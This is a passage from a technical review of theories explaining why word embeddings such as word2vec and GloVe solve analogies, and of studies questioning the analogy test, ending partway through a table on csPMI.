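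The approximation is better for joint probabilities than for PMI. In the experiments, the average error was 5% for vectors fitted to the joint probabilities and 17% for those fitted to PMI. PMI is what remains after the larger terms cancel, and the theory allows an error about as large as PMI itself, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the analogies work.

### Averaging out the noise

To do that, Arora and colleagues started from the ratio condition and allowed it to be noisy. For a pair such as *king* and *man*, they assumed that

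ln [p(w|king)/p(w|man)] = r(w) + noise,

where r(w) is the same for every pair in the relation. According to their model, the left side is approximately v_w·(v_king − v_man)/d. This gives one equation for each word w in the vocabulary, 68,430 in their experiments, while the offset *king* − *man* has only a few hundred unknown entries.

Finding the offset is therefore like fitting a line through many scattered points. Errors that push the equations in different directions mostly cancel. Arora and colleagues proved that the noise in the offset, relative to the offset's length, is about √(d/n) times the noise in the equations, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words. With 300 dimensions and 68,430 words, this factor is about 1/15, ignoring constants. If there were as many dimensions as words, the factor would be 1 and the errors would not cancel.

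This explains how low-dimensional vectors could do better than the full table. With 3CosAdd, SGNS clearly beat Levy and Goldberg's sparse vectors. But with 3CosMul the sparse vectors did about as well, so having few dimensions is at most part of the explanation.

The proof has two main conditions. The word vectors must have a reasonable spread along every dimension, and the noise must be unrelated to their pattern. Only the first condition was tested. The proof also assumes the ratio condition, as in 2014. The theory explains how a parallelogram could survive compression, but not why the text contains one.

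The experiments support the view that an offset is a shared direction plus noise. For each relation in the Google set, Arora and colleagues found the direction that best fitted the offsets. The average cosine between an offset and this direction was 0.51, compared with 0.035 for the next-best direction. A cosine of 0.51 means that only about a quarter of an offset's squared length lies along the shared direction, so the noise is considerable. They also grouped similar offsets from the test questions and replaced each one with its group's shared direction, which raised skip-gram's accuracy on the Google set from 70% to 80%. They called this method cheating because it exploits the fact that the test contains many questions about each relation, but it wouldn't work if the shared directions didn't exist.

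Vectors trained directly on the model's formula for joint probabilities solved 71% of the Google questions, about the same as skip-gram. They solved 53% of the Microsoft questions, which test grammar, compared with 57% for skip-gram and 62% for CBOW. They probably did worse on grammar because the model ignores word order. For example, *thinks* is more likely than *think* to follow *she*, and a slowly drifting topic cannot capture that. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) extended the model to include syntax.

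### Text as a walk through a semantic space

Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2015), in *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes*, returned to the idea from psychology that concepts are points in a space. In their basic model, each word i has a position x_i in a hidden semantic space, and a sentence is a random walk from word to word. The probability of stepping from word i to word j is

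p(j|i) = exp(−|x_i − x_j|²/σ²)/Z_i,

where σ sets the typical length of a step and Z_i again makes the probabilities add up to 1. A word at distance σ is about 20 times as likely to come next as a word at distance 2σ.

With enough text, −ln p(j|i) approaches |x_i − x_j|²/σ² plus a term that depends only on i. The co-occurrence counts can therefore be used to estimate the distances between words, and those distances determine the words' positions, apart from rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole map. Hashimoto and colleagues call this metric recovery.

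They showed that existing algorithms can be rewritten as versions of it. Since |x − c|² = |x|² + |c|² − 2x·c, a dot product can be written in terms of a squared distance and two squared lengths, and GloVe's biases can absorb the squared lengths. GloVe then becomes a weighted form of multidimensional scaling, an old technique for drawing a map from a table of distances. For SGNS, the result also requires assuming that a word's squared distance from the origin grows with the logarithm of its frequency. Arora and colleagues derived the same kind of relationship in their model. The correlation between squared length and log frequency was 0.75 in the vectors they trained, but much weaker in word2vec and GloVe vectors.

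The offsets follow from the formula for p(j|i). For any context word w,

ln p(w|king) − ln p(w|man) = 2x_w·(x_king − x_man)/σ² + a constant,

where the constant doesn't depend on w. If *king*, *man*, *queen* and *woman* form a parallelogram in the semantic space, their probability ratios match up to a constant factor, and an algorithm that recovers the space recovers the parallelogram with it. But this moves the question to the semantic space. The evidence for parallelograms there comes from small experiments like those of Rumelhart and Abrahamson.

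To support the link to psychology, Hashimoto and colleagues tested word vectors on two other kinds of reasoning problem that the psychologist Robert Sternberg had explained with the same sort of space. One is completing a series, such as *penny*, *nickel*, *dime*, by moving further along a line. Given *body*, *arm*, *hand*, the vectors produced *fingers*. The other is choosing the word that best fits a group by finding the candidate nearest to the group's centre. According to Allen, the 2016 version of the work also showed that co-occurrence statistics correlate with human judgements and approximately pass two tests of whether they fit a Euclidean space, where ordinary straight-line distances apply.

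To test metric recovery more directly, they built an algorithm that fits distances to the counts. It solved 73.7% of the Google questions, compared with 73.3% for word2vec and 71.7% for GloVe. On analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, it scored 39.2% and word2vec scored 42.0%. Fitting distances therefore works about as well as the established methods, but this doesn't show that people produce text by walking through a space.

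Hashimoto and colleagues themselves pointed out two flaws in the simple walk. Each step depends only on the current word, so the topic is lost whenever the walk reaches a word like *the*. And since the walk visits frequent words often, they have to lie close to all other words. To fix these flaws, they replaced the walk from word to word with the walk of a hidden topic. Each word's probability then depends on its distance from the topic and on a separate number for its general frequency, which makes the model much more like that of Arora and colleagues.

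### Words that paraphrase other words

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017) objected that the drifting-topic theory requires word vectors with the right spread to exist before training recovers them. Instead of making an assumption about the vectors, they assumed that all words are equally frequent rather than following Zipf's law. Their title, "Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity", is a fair summary of the result.

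They define a paraphrase of a set of words, such as {*man*, *royal*}, as a word that predicts nearly the same neighbours as the set does. More precisely, it is the word that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between its predictions and the set's.

The neighbours of a set are harder to define than those of a single word. Skip-gram treats the words around a given word as independent of one another, and from this Gittens and colleagues derived

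p(w|man, royal) ∝ p(w|man)·p(w|royal)/p(w),

where ∝ means "proportional to". With the full softmax, p(w|man) is proportional to exp(v_man·c_w), so the product of the first two factors is proportional to exp((v_man + v_royal)·c_w). These are the neighbours that a word with the vector v_man + v_royal would predict. If all words are equally frequent, p(w) is a constant and drops out, and the sum of the vectors is exactly the paraphrase.

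The analogy then takes two lines. If *king* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*} and *queen* paraphrases {*woman*, *royal*}, then

v_king = v_man + v_royal and v_queen = v_woman + v_royal,

so *king* − *man* equals *queen* − *woman*. *Royal* cancels, which means that the relation doesn't need to correspond to any actual word.

Real word frequencies are unequal and roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common word occurs about 1,000 times as often as the 1,000th. Suppose *the* makes up 5% of all words and 5% of the neighbours of both *man* and *royal*, while *crown* makes up 0.01% of all words, 0.02% of the neighbours of *man* and 0.1% of the neighbours of *royal*. Under the correct formula, *the* is 25 times as likely as *crown* to appear around the pair. Adding the vectors leaves out the division by p(w), which makes *the* 12,500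 times as likely.

Gittens and colleagues accept that equal word frequencies are unrealistic. They prove that when frequencies are unequal, the paraphrase is the solution to a system of non-linear equations, and that this solution is usually not the sum. To defend their theorem, they cite Mikolov and colleagues' finding that addition works better when training discards many occurrences of frequent words, which brings the frequencies closer together. The analogy scores fit this only partly, because discarding frequent words helped hierarchical softmax but not SGNS.

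The assumption matters more for sums than for analogies. If both paraphrases are exact, dividing the formula for *king* by the formula for *queen* cancels p(w) and p(w|royal), leaving p(w|king)/p(w|queen) ∝ p(w|man)/p(w|woman). This is the ratio condition up to a constant factor, and it holds whatever the word frequencies are. The more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the full softmax, while SGNS approximates PMI instead of ln p(w|a). Allen and Hospedales's 2019 paraphrase theory works with PMI for this reason.

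### The measured shape of SGNS vectors

Arora and colleagues anticipated doubts about their assumption that word vectors are random and evenly spread. They argued that their proofs need only two properties, both of which can be checked on trained vectors and are compatible with clusters of related words. One is that Z_t is nearly constant. In their own vectors, it mostly stayed within 10% of its average across 1,000 random directions. It also varied little in vectors trained by other algorithms, especially GloVe and CBOW.

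The other property is that the word vectors spread fairly evenly across d perpendicular directions. Singular values measure the spread along each direction, and the smallest must not be too far below the typical one (the root mean square). The typical value was 3.1 times the smallest in both Arora and colleagues' own vectors and skip-gram's, 1.4 times in GloVe's and 10.1 times in CBOW's. They counted all of these ratios as small constants. But evenness doesn't predict how well an algorithm solves analogies, since CBOW's vectors were the least even and had the best Google score, 74%, while GloVe's were the most even and scored 73%.

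Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, examined SGNS more directly and found that its vectors are far from evenly spread. They trained 50-entry vectors on a standard sample of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of about 70,000, and picked 100 words from each of four frequency bands. All 400 had a clearly positive dot product with the average word vector, whereas about half would have a negative one if the vectors pointed equally in all directions. The word vectors occupy a narrow cone, and the context vectors point the opposite way, so almost every word vector has a negative dot product with almost every context vector. GloVe's vectors showed neither pattern.

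The cause is negative sampling. At the start of training all dot products are near zero, so a random word pushes as hard as a real neighbour pulls. With k random words for each real one, the pushes outnumber the pulls k to one and drive the two sets of vectors apart. As the dot products become negative, the pushes weaken until they balance the pulls. For *tuesday*, trained with k = 5, the average pull settled at 0.693 and the average push at 0.138, a ratio of almost exactly 5. When Mimno and Thompson varied k from 1 to 15, the word vectors lined up more closely with their average as k rose, in all ten runs for each value. The window size hardly affected the pattern, and the number of dimensions had a much smaller effect than k.

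This is roughly what we would expect from the formula PMI − ln k. A larger k lowers every dot product by the same amount, and SGNS can produce this shift by adding a common vector m to every word vector and subtracting it from every context vector.

Arora and colleagues' model is therefore wrong for SGNS in assuming a single vector per word, and its strict assumption that the vectors are evenly spread is also wrong. Their checks were not well suited to detecting the cone. In several hundred dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to m, so Z_t looks stable for most directions. The other check was on the smallest singular value, but a shared direction mainly affects the largest.

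The damage to the explanation of analogies is smaller than it looks, because any component that all word vectors share cancels in an offset: (a + m) − (b + m) = a − b. Mimno and Thompson didn't test analogies, but they subtracted the average vector before comparing the model's word similarities with human ratings. The correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. The averaging argument also doesn't need the topic model. If SGNS reproduces PMI − ln k with errors, each context word still provides one noisy equation for the offset, with c_w in place of v_w. The argument then requires the context vectors to be spread over all the dimensions and the errors to be unrelated to them.

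### Unequal eigenvalues

A later objection is that the eigenvalues of the PMI table don't fit an even spread. If PMI(w,u) is v_w·v_u/d, these eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of the word vectors. Perfectly evenly spread vectors have the same singular value in every direction, so the table would have d equal eigenvalues and the rest would be zero. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, measured the eigenvalues on Wikipedia text and found them spread over a broad range, with no cluster of nearly equal ones.

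The figures of Arora and colleagues already suggested that the vectors are not evenly spread. A typical singular value was 3.1 times the smallest, so the smallest eigenvalue is only about a tenth of the average. For CBOW it is about a hundredth. Their theorem on noise still holds at a ratio of 3, though with a weaker guarantee, so the objection rules out a perfectly even spread but does not refute the theorem. However, this weaker version relies on a spread that they measured and that the theory no longer explains.

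A second problem, which Korchinski and colleagues consider more fundamental, is that the drifting topic and the random walk both assume a space whose geometry is unrelated to the ratio condition. If that were right, we would not expect the leading eigenvectors of the PMI table to line up with the relations in analogies, but Karkada and colleagues found that they do. Korchinski and colleagues therefore build the space from the words' attributes, such as royal or female, which makes the ratio condition part of its geometry.

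## Doubts about what the analogy test measures, from 2016

The theories described so far try to explain why the word pairs in a relation share an offset. The main evidence for a shared offset was the accuracy of 3CosAdd, although Levy and Goldberg had found in 2014 that accuracy fell sharply when they compared only the directions of the offsets. From 2016, several researchers examined how much of 3CosAdd's accuracy comes from the offsets.

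### Right answers from the wrong direction

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that for the analogy "a is to b as c is to d", 3CosAdd can find d even if b − a and d − c point in different directions. If b − a is short, b − a + c stays close to c. The nearest word is then likely to be c itself, but the rule excludes c, so it returns c's nearest neighbour instead. For *debug*, *debugging* and *scream*, that neighbour may well be *screaming*, whatever the direction of b − a.

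Suppose, in two dimensions, that *scream* is at (10, 0), *screaming* at (10, 2) and *shout* at (8, 5). The offset from *scream* to *screaming* is (0, 2). If the example pair's offset is (0, −1), which points in the opposite direction, adding it to *scream* gives (10, −1). The cosine of this point is 0.995 with *scream*, 0.956 with *screaming* and 0.79 with *shout*. With *scream* excluded, 3CosAdd returns *screaming*, the right answer.

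To see how often this happens, Linzen compared 3CosAdd on the Google set with simpler rules. One returns the nearest neighbour of c and ignores the example pair completely. Another returns the word nearest to b + c, which ignores a. Linzen used three sets of SGNS vectors that differed only in their windows:

| Window (words on either side) | 3CosAdd | Nearest to b + c | Nearest to c |
|---|---|---|---|
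| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The offset helps, since 3CosAdd did much better than the simpler rules, but the gain varied by relation. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was the correct answer 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the correct answer 45% of the time. The vectors trained with the smallest context window had the lowest overall accuracy but gained the most from the offset, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how consistent the offsets are.

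Linzen also reversed the original questions, which go from capitals to countries. If *Greece* − *Athens* matches *Iraq* − *Baghdad*, the same offset with its sign changed should lead from the countries back to the capitals. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%. This is easy to explain, because a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. The fall from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals is harder to explain that way. The changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in how often the nearest neighbour of c was correct.

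Finally, Linzen allowed the test to return the question words as answers. The top answer was then c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%, so at most 2% of the answers were correct. When the test program rules out the question words, a correct answer is weaker evidence about where the vectors lie, although Linzen acknowledges that a sensible person would rule them out too.

### Easy and difficult relations

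The Google set also covers few kinds of relation. Capitals and their countries make up 57% of its semantic questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) therefore introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. These pairs combine into nearly 100,000 questions. Ten relations are inflections (*strong*, *stronger*); ten are derivations, which add a prefix or suffix to make a new word (*create*, *recreate*); ten are lexicographic (synonyms, opposites, parts and wholes); and ten are encyclopaedic (capitals, animal sounds, colours of things). If a question has several reasonable answers, BATS accepts any of them.

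GloVe vectors that solved 80.4% of the Google questions solved only 28.5% of BATS. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors made by singular value decomposition of a PMI table, and the best of these solved 22.1%. Their accuracy on individual relations ranged from zero to 77%:

| Relation | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Encyclopaedic | 77% |
| Regular plurals (*student*, *students*) | Inflection | 71% |
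| Comparatives (*strong*, *stronger*) | Inflection | 61% |
| Two-way opposites (*up*, *down*) | Lexicographic | 33% |
| Male and female (*actor*, *actress*) | Encyclopaedic | 25% |
| Verbs with *re-* (*create*, *recreate*) | Derivation | 24% |
| Synonyms (*sofa*, *couch*) | Lexicographic | 16% |
| Animal sounds (*dog*, *bark*) | Encyclopaedic | 3% |
| Nouns with *-less* (*life*, *lifeless*) | Derivation | 0% |

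GloVe did well and badly on mostly the same relations. Word frequency explains some of the failures, but accuracy was also low on several derivational relations whose words were about as common as those in easier relations. A typical mistake was to answer "cherry is to red as potato is to what?" with *potatoes*, a close neighbour of *potato* that the rule does not exclude.

*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) examined this dependence on close neighbours in published GloVe and word2vec vectors. Accuracy on BATS fell steadily as c and the correct answer became less similar. This would explain why GloVe got 59% of the inflections right but only 8% of the derivations. *Happy* and *happiness*, for example, are different parts of speech, so they appear near rather different words in text and their vectors are further apart.

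Closeness doesn't explain everything. Rogers and colleagues tested ten analogies whose correct answer was *remarry*, all with *marry* as c but each with a different example pair. Only *apply* and *reapply* produced the right answer. *Tell* and *retell* gave *betrothed*, *acquire* and *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, and most of the others gave *marries* or *marrying*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same every time, so the different answers must have come from differences between the example pairs' offsets. The margins were often small. With *tell* and *retell*, *betrothed* had a cosine of 0.51 and *remarry* had 0.49.

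The vectors may contain the relevant information even when the score is low. Rogers and colleagues also tested LRCos, a method that learns from many example pairs. Given words such as *sister*, *wife* and *woman*, it trains a classifier to recognise the class they belong to, then looks for a member of that class close to *king*. LRCos was much more accurate than 3CosAdd and did just as well when the question words were allowed as answers. It also did worse when the answer was far from c. It works only when the answers form a coherent class, which synonyms do not.

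### Letting the question words win

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, asked why anyone should expect analogies from vectors that training has grouped by similarity. *Frenchman*, *Spaniard* and *Dane* should lie close together, and so should *French*, *Spanish* and *Danish*. Swapping the vectors of *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* would leave the groups and the average similarity within them unchanged, but it would break the analogies between people and languages.

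This argument is a fair warning about similarity tests, which could miss the swap, but it is less convincing about SGNS, because SGNS has to fit each word's co-occurrences with every context. *Frenchman* presumably appears near *Paris* more often than *Spaniard* does, so swapping their vectors would increase the training loss.

Schluter's measurements are harder to dismiss. On the Google set, GloVe vectors of three sizes scored as follows:

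| Dimensions | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| 300 | 71.9% | 19.4% |

The 300-entry vectors scored highest under the usual rule, which excludes the question words as answers, and lowest when those words were allowed. Rescaling all vectors to length one before the test, which is standard practice, raised their score under the usual rule from 65.3% to 71.9%.

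Schluter also criticised the popular plots in which lines from countries to capitals run side by side. These plots use principal component analysis, which projects the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. If the countries form one cluster and the capitals another, the direction of greatest variation probably runs from one cluster to the other. The lines then look roughly parallel even if the plot joins each country to the wrong capital.

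The exclusion rule matters most when the correct answer could be one of the question words. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) studied well-known examples cited as evidence of sexism in word vectors. Using word2vec vectors trained on Google News, they asked "he is to doctor as she is to what?" and got *nurse*. With *man* and *woman* in place of *he* and *she*, the answer was *gynecologist*. Under the exclusion rule, the answer can never be *doctor*, even if the vectors contain no bias. When Nissim and colleagues allowed the question words, both questions returned *doctor*. The same change lowered accuracy on the Google set from 74% to 21% for 3CosAdd, and from 75% to 47% for 3CosMul.

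However, the answer *doctor* isn't good evidence of fairness either. 3CosAdd treats b and c identically, so "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" is the same calculation as "man is to woman as doctor is to what?" In the second version, *doctor* is c, and Linzen found that c was the top answer to nearly every question. For the same reason, *king* − *man* + *woman* gives *king*.

Other choices can also change the answer. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different rule, which looks for pairs of words that are within a set distance of each other and have an offset similar to the one between *man* and *woman*. With their settings, the counterpart of *doctor* was *midwife*. Lowering the distance limit from 1 to 0.8 changed it to *doctors*. Increasing the vocabulary from 50,000 words to 100,000 changed it to *gynecologist*, which had been just too rare for the smaller vocabulary.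 Another group accidentally entered a question about racial stereotypes the wrong way round, but searched further down the list of answers and still found one that seemed to confirm the stereotype. Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors contain human biases, but consider analogies a poor way to detect them.

### Measuring the offsets directly

These criticisms left open whether the offsets in a relation are parallel at all. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the test from the property it was meant to measure. Write o₁ for the offset b − a and o₂ for d − c. Because d = c + o₂, the dot product of the 3CosAdd sum with the correct answer is

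(c + o₁)·d = c·d + o₁·c + o₁·o₂.

The term c·d measures how similar the correct answer is to c, and o₁·c is the same for every candidate. Only o₁·o₂ measures whether the offsets agree. In the Google News vectors, c·d was by far the largest term on average. The average of o₁·o₂ was almost always smaller, but it was positive for every relation in BATS.

The formula also explains why c usually wins when the rule allows it. For vectors of length one, d scores higher than c if

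o₁·o₂ > 1 − c·d.

The squared length of o₂ is 2(1 − c·d), so if the two offsets are equally long, this condition is equivalent to cos(o₁, o₂) > 1/2. The angle between the offsets must then be less than 60 degrees, whatever their shared length.

Fournier and colleagues therefore rejected short offsets as the explanation for why c is the word nearest the sum. In the Google News vectors, a typical offset is about as long as a word vector, so adding it moves the sum a long way from c. The nearest word can still be c, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has many directions that lead away from all the words at once. If o₁ were perpendicular to every word vector, (c + o₁)·x would equal c·x for every candidate x, and the ranking would be the same as without the offset. Two-dimensional pictures, including the *scream* example, are misleading in this respect.

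Fournier and colleagues defined two scores to measure parallelism itself. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of all the pairs in a relation. It is 1 if the offsets all point the same way and about 0 if they point in random directions.

The OCS can be positive even if the vectors don't encode the relation. If countries lie in one region and capitals in another, the offsets from *France* to *Beijing* and from *China* to *Paris* will also point in similar directions. The pairing consistency score (PCS) corrects for this. Fournier and colleagues kept the first words of a relation in place, shuffled the second words so that every pair was wrong, and calculated the cosines between the new offsets. They did this 50 times. The PCS is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs, so 0.5 is chance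 and 1 is perfect separation.

These are the results for the Google News vectors, averaged over each type of relation in BATS:

| | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopaedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd accuracy | 68.6% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 6.3% |
| Same, question words allowed | 9.9% | 0.5% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| OCS, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| OCS, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
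| PCS, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

A cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and one of 0.031 to about 88 degrees. Even for inflections, the typical angle is well above the 60-degree limit for beating c. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the offsets as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more aligned than expected by chance.

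This agrees fairly well with the average cosine of 0.51 that Arora and colleagues had measured between an offset and its relation's shared direction. If the rest of each offset is unrelated noise, two offsets should have a cosine of about 0.51², or 0.26.

Some of the alignment comes only from the positions of the word classes. For encyclopaedic relations, shuffling the pairs barely lowered the OCS, from 0.198 to 0.170, and pairs made by joining words from two different encyclopaedic relations had an even higher OCS, 0.260. Inflections show the clearest real regularity, since true pairs scored well above shuffled ones on both measures. Derivations had a higher PCS than encyclopaedic relations even though 3CosAdd solved fewer of them. The encyclopaedic score hardly changed when question words were allowed as answers, probably because some BATS questions have a question word as the right answer,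 such as "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer is *white*.

The usual test can also rank sets of vectors in the wrong order. Of the six sets tested, Numberbatch, whose vectors combine text with a database of general knowledge, had the highest PCS for inflections, at 0.924, but its 3CosAdd accuracy was only 36%, about half that of word2vec. Work on training in 2025 found that accuracy can also stay high while offsets get noisier.

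An explanation of the analogies therefore has to account for a weak shared direction, wide variation between pairs, and large differences between relations. The ratio condition describes an ideal case that real relations only approach. Some researchers prefer a weaker claim than the parallelogram, that offsets in a relation are parallel but can differ in length. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) adopts this view and cites the measurements of Fournier and colleagues in support. But those scores already ignore length, and the average cosines are below 0.3, whereas parallel offsets would have a cosine of 1.

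### Do people make parallelograms?

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram in 1973 as a model of human reasoning and tested it on 30 mammals. Word vectors made it possible to test the model on far more words. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the offsets in word vectors with people's judgements of how similar two relations are. The offsets matched the judgements better for some relations than for others. Chen and colleagues also found evidence of limits imposed by the geometry. For instance, the cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but psychologists have long known that people can judge a to be more like b than b is like a.

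In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths studied answers that people produced themselves. Their data include 26,265 answers to 846 questions of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" They compared the parallelogram with two simpler rules. One ranks words by their similarity to C. The other selects words near C if A is closer to B than to C, and words near B if A is closer to C. The parallelogram predicted the most popular answers well, but the simpler rules better explained the full range of answers. They concluded that the parallelogram alone cannot explain how people form even the simplest analogies.

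However, people may recognise good analogies more easily than they produce them. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma-3-27B. Each model answered each problem 40 times. They then recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 analogies, some completed by people and some by models, from 1 to 7.

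Raters scored the answers of five of the six models higher than people's answers, but only by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", they gave the models' answer, *shock*, 6.38 and the best human answer, *chaos*, 5.62. Most of the difference came from the many weak answers that only a few people gave. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse.

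They then used GloVe vectors to measure how well each answer fitted a parallelogram, taking the cosine between B − A and D − C. The models' advantage in the ratings was larger when their answers fitted better relative to the human ones, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.2. This held even among the most common answers. Greater similarity to C did not go with higher ratings, and in one analysis it went with slightly lower ones. Rarer words got higher ratings, but this did not account for the effect of parallelogram fit.

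The results still support part of the 2020 finding. Similarity to C remained the better predictor of which answers people and models gave overall. The 0.1% of the vocabulary most similar to C included 84% of human answers and 89% of the models' answers, compared with 78% and 86% for the 0.1% that the parallelogram rule ranked highest. The parallelogram measure was also only weakly related to quality. Its correlation with the ratings across individual analogies was 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation.

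Liu and colleagues also adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit parallelograms more closely, by training a single transformation on 123,454 example analogies. With the adjusted vectors, a person's answer ranked first 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%. The correlation between the ratings and the answers' closeness to B − A + C rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

This is evidence about how people judge analogies, but it doesn't explain why training on co-occurrences produces parallelograms. The study used the original GloVe vectors as a fixed measure, and they were trained before anyone rated an answer. The adjusted vectors were explicitly trained to form parallelograms, which is not a goal of SGNS. The study also doesn't show that the language models find their answers by adding and subtracting vectors. Parallelograms in the models' internal vectors predicted the ratings much less well than parallelograms in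 GloVe, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09 for words presented alone, compared with 0.19 for GloVe.

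## An explanation from how often the paired words co-occur, 2018 to 2020

Checking the ratio condition for a single analogy can require comparing 100,000 ratios, one for each word in the vocabulary. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for a condition that depends mainly on the counts of the analogy's own words and doesn't assume evenly spread vectors or equal word frequencies, as earlier theories did. They arrived at a single number for each pair of words, which measures how often the two appear near each other.

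### One number for each pair

The number is co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI:

csPMI(x,y) = PMI(x,y) + ln p(x,y).

Writing out the PMI gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

csPMI(x,y) = ln [p(x|y)·p(y|x)],

where p(y|x) is the share of x's neighbours that are y. Suppose *France* makes up 4% of the neighbours of *Paris*, and *Paris* makes up 1% of the neighbours of *France*. Their csPMI is then ln(0.04 × 0.01) ≈ −7.8. If *Ottawa* and *Canada* have the same two percentages but are half as common in the text, their csPMI is also −7.8, although their PMI is higher by ln 2.

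The theorem concerns SGNS or GloVe vectors with no reconstruction error. It states that a set of word pairs forms a linear analogy exactly when three conditions hold. For the pairs *man*–*king* and *woman*–*queen*, they are:

1. The csPMI is the same for every pair, so csPMI(man, king) = csPMI(woman, queen).
2. The values across the pairs also match, so csPMI(man, woman) = csPMI(king, queen).
3. The four words are coplanar in context, which means that their rows in the table the model is fitting lie in a single flat plane.

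The first two conditions are meant to make the opposite sides of a four-sided figure equally long, and the third to make the figure flat.

### From distances to counts

The proof starts from the squared length of an offset, written as dot products:

|v_x − v_y|² = v_x·v_x + v_y·v_y − 2 v_x·v_y.

These are dot products between word vectors, but SGNS fits PMI to dot products between word vectors and context vectors. To connect the two, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that each word's context vector is a fixed multiple of its word vector, c_w = λv_w, with λ positive. Multiplying the equation by λ then turns every dot product into an entry of the PMI table:

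λ|v_x − v_y|² = PMI(x,x) + PMI(y,y) − 2 PMI(x,y).

The constant ln k cancels, and so do the biases in GloVe. The right side is the negative of 2 PMI(x,y) − PMI(x,x) − PMI(y,y), so the remaining task is to deal with PMI(x,x) and PMI(y,y), which depend on how often a word appears near itself. The proof assumes that p(w,w) = s·p(w), meaning that every word makes up the same share s of its own neighbours. Then PMI(w,w) = ln s − ln p(w), and

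λ|v_x − v_y|² = 2 ln s − csPMI(x,y).

Two pairs with the same csPMI therefore have offsets of the same length.

Ethayarajh and colleagues revised the theorem considerably after the first version:

| | 2018 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for an analogy | Equal csPMI within each pair | The same, plus equal csPMI across pairs and coplanar rows |
| Reconstruction of the table | Exact | Exact |
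| Words near themselves | p(w,w) = p(w) | p(w,w) = s·p(w) |
| Context vectors | Interchangeable with word vectors | Word vectors times λ |

Ethayarajh and colleagues' poster at the 2019 ACL conference already had the three conditions and the more general distance formula. The changes make the theorem more plausible. Read literally, p(w,w) = p(w) means that all of a word's neighbours are the word itself.

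The weaker assumption of a constant share s is still strong. Ethayarajh and colleagues support it with a correlation of 0.825 between p(w,w) and p(w), but the correlation would also be high under quite different assumptions. For example, if words appeared near themselves only as often as chance predicts, p(w,w) would equal p(w)². With a vocabulary of 100,000 words that follows Zipf's law exactly, p(w)² and p(w) have a correlation of about 0.90, because a few very common words dominate the calculation.

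### Sums, distances and the published evidence

The theorem has a consequence for adding word vectors. If z = x + y, then getting from x to z means moving by the vector y, and getting from y to z means moving by the vector x. The assumptions also give λ|v_w|² = ln s − ln p(w) − ln k, so rarer words have longer vectors. The sum is therefore closer to the rarer word. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive this by treating the sum as an analogy with a "null word" at the zero vector, which gives

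csPMI(x,z) = ln p(y) + δ,

where δ is a constant for the model. In their example, the sum of *the* and *apple* has more in common with *apple*. Many methods for combining word vectors deliberately give frequent words less weight, and on this account plain addition does so automatically.

This property would be useful, but Ethayarajh and colleagues could not test it directly, because the sum is not a real word and so has no counts. The implication that rare words have longer vectors is the opposite of what Arora and colleagues derived, and they found only a weak link between length and frequency in word2vec.

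The formula for distance is easier to test. If it were exact, plotting squared distance against −csPMI would give a straight line. For randomly chosen word pairs from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.502, or 0.514 after rescaling all vectors to length one, so csPMI accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in squared distance. Words with a higher csPMI do tend to be closer together, but many theories of word vectors predict that.

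Ethayarajh and colleagues also computed csPMI for the 14 relations in the Google analogy set. These are some of the results:

| Relation | Mean csPMI | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
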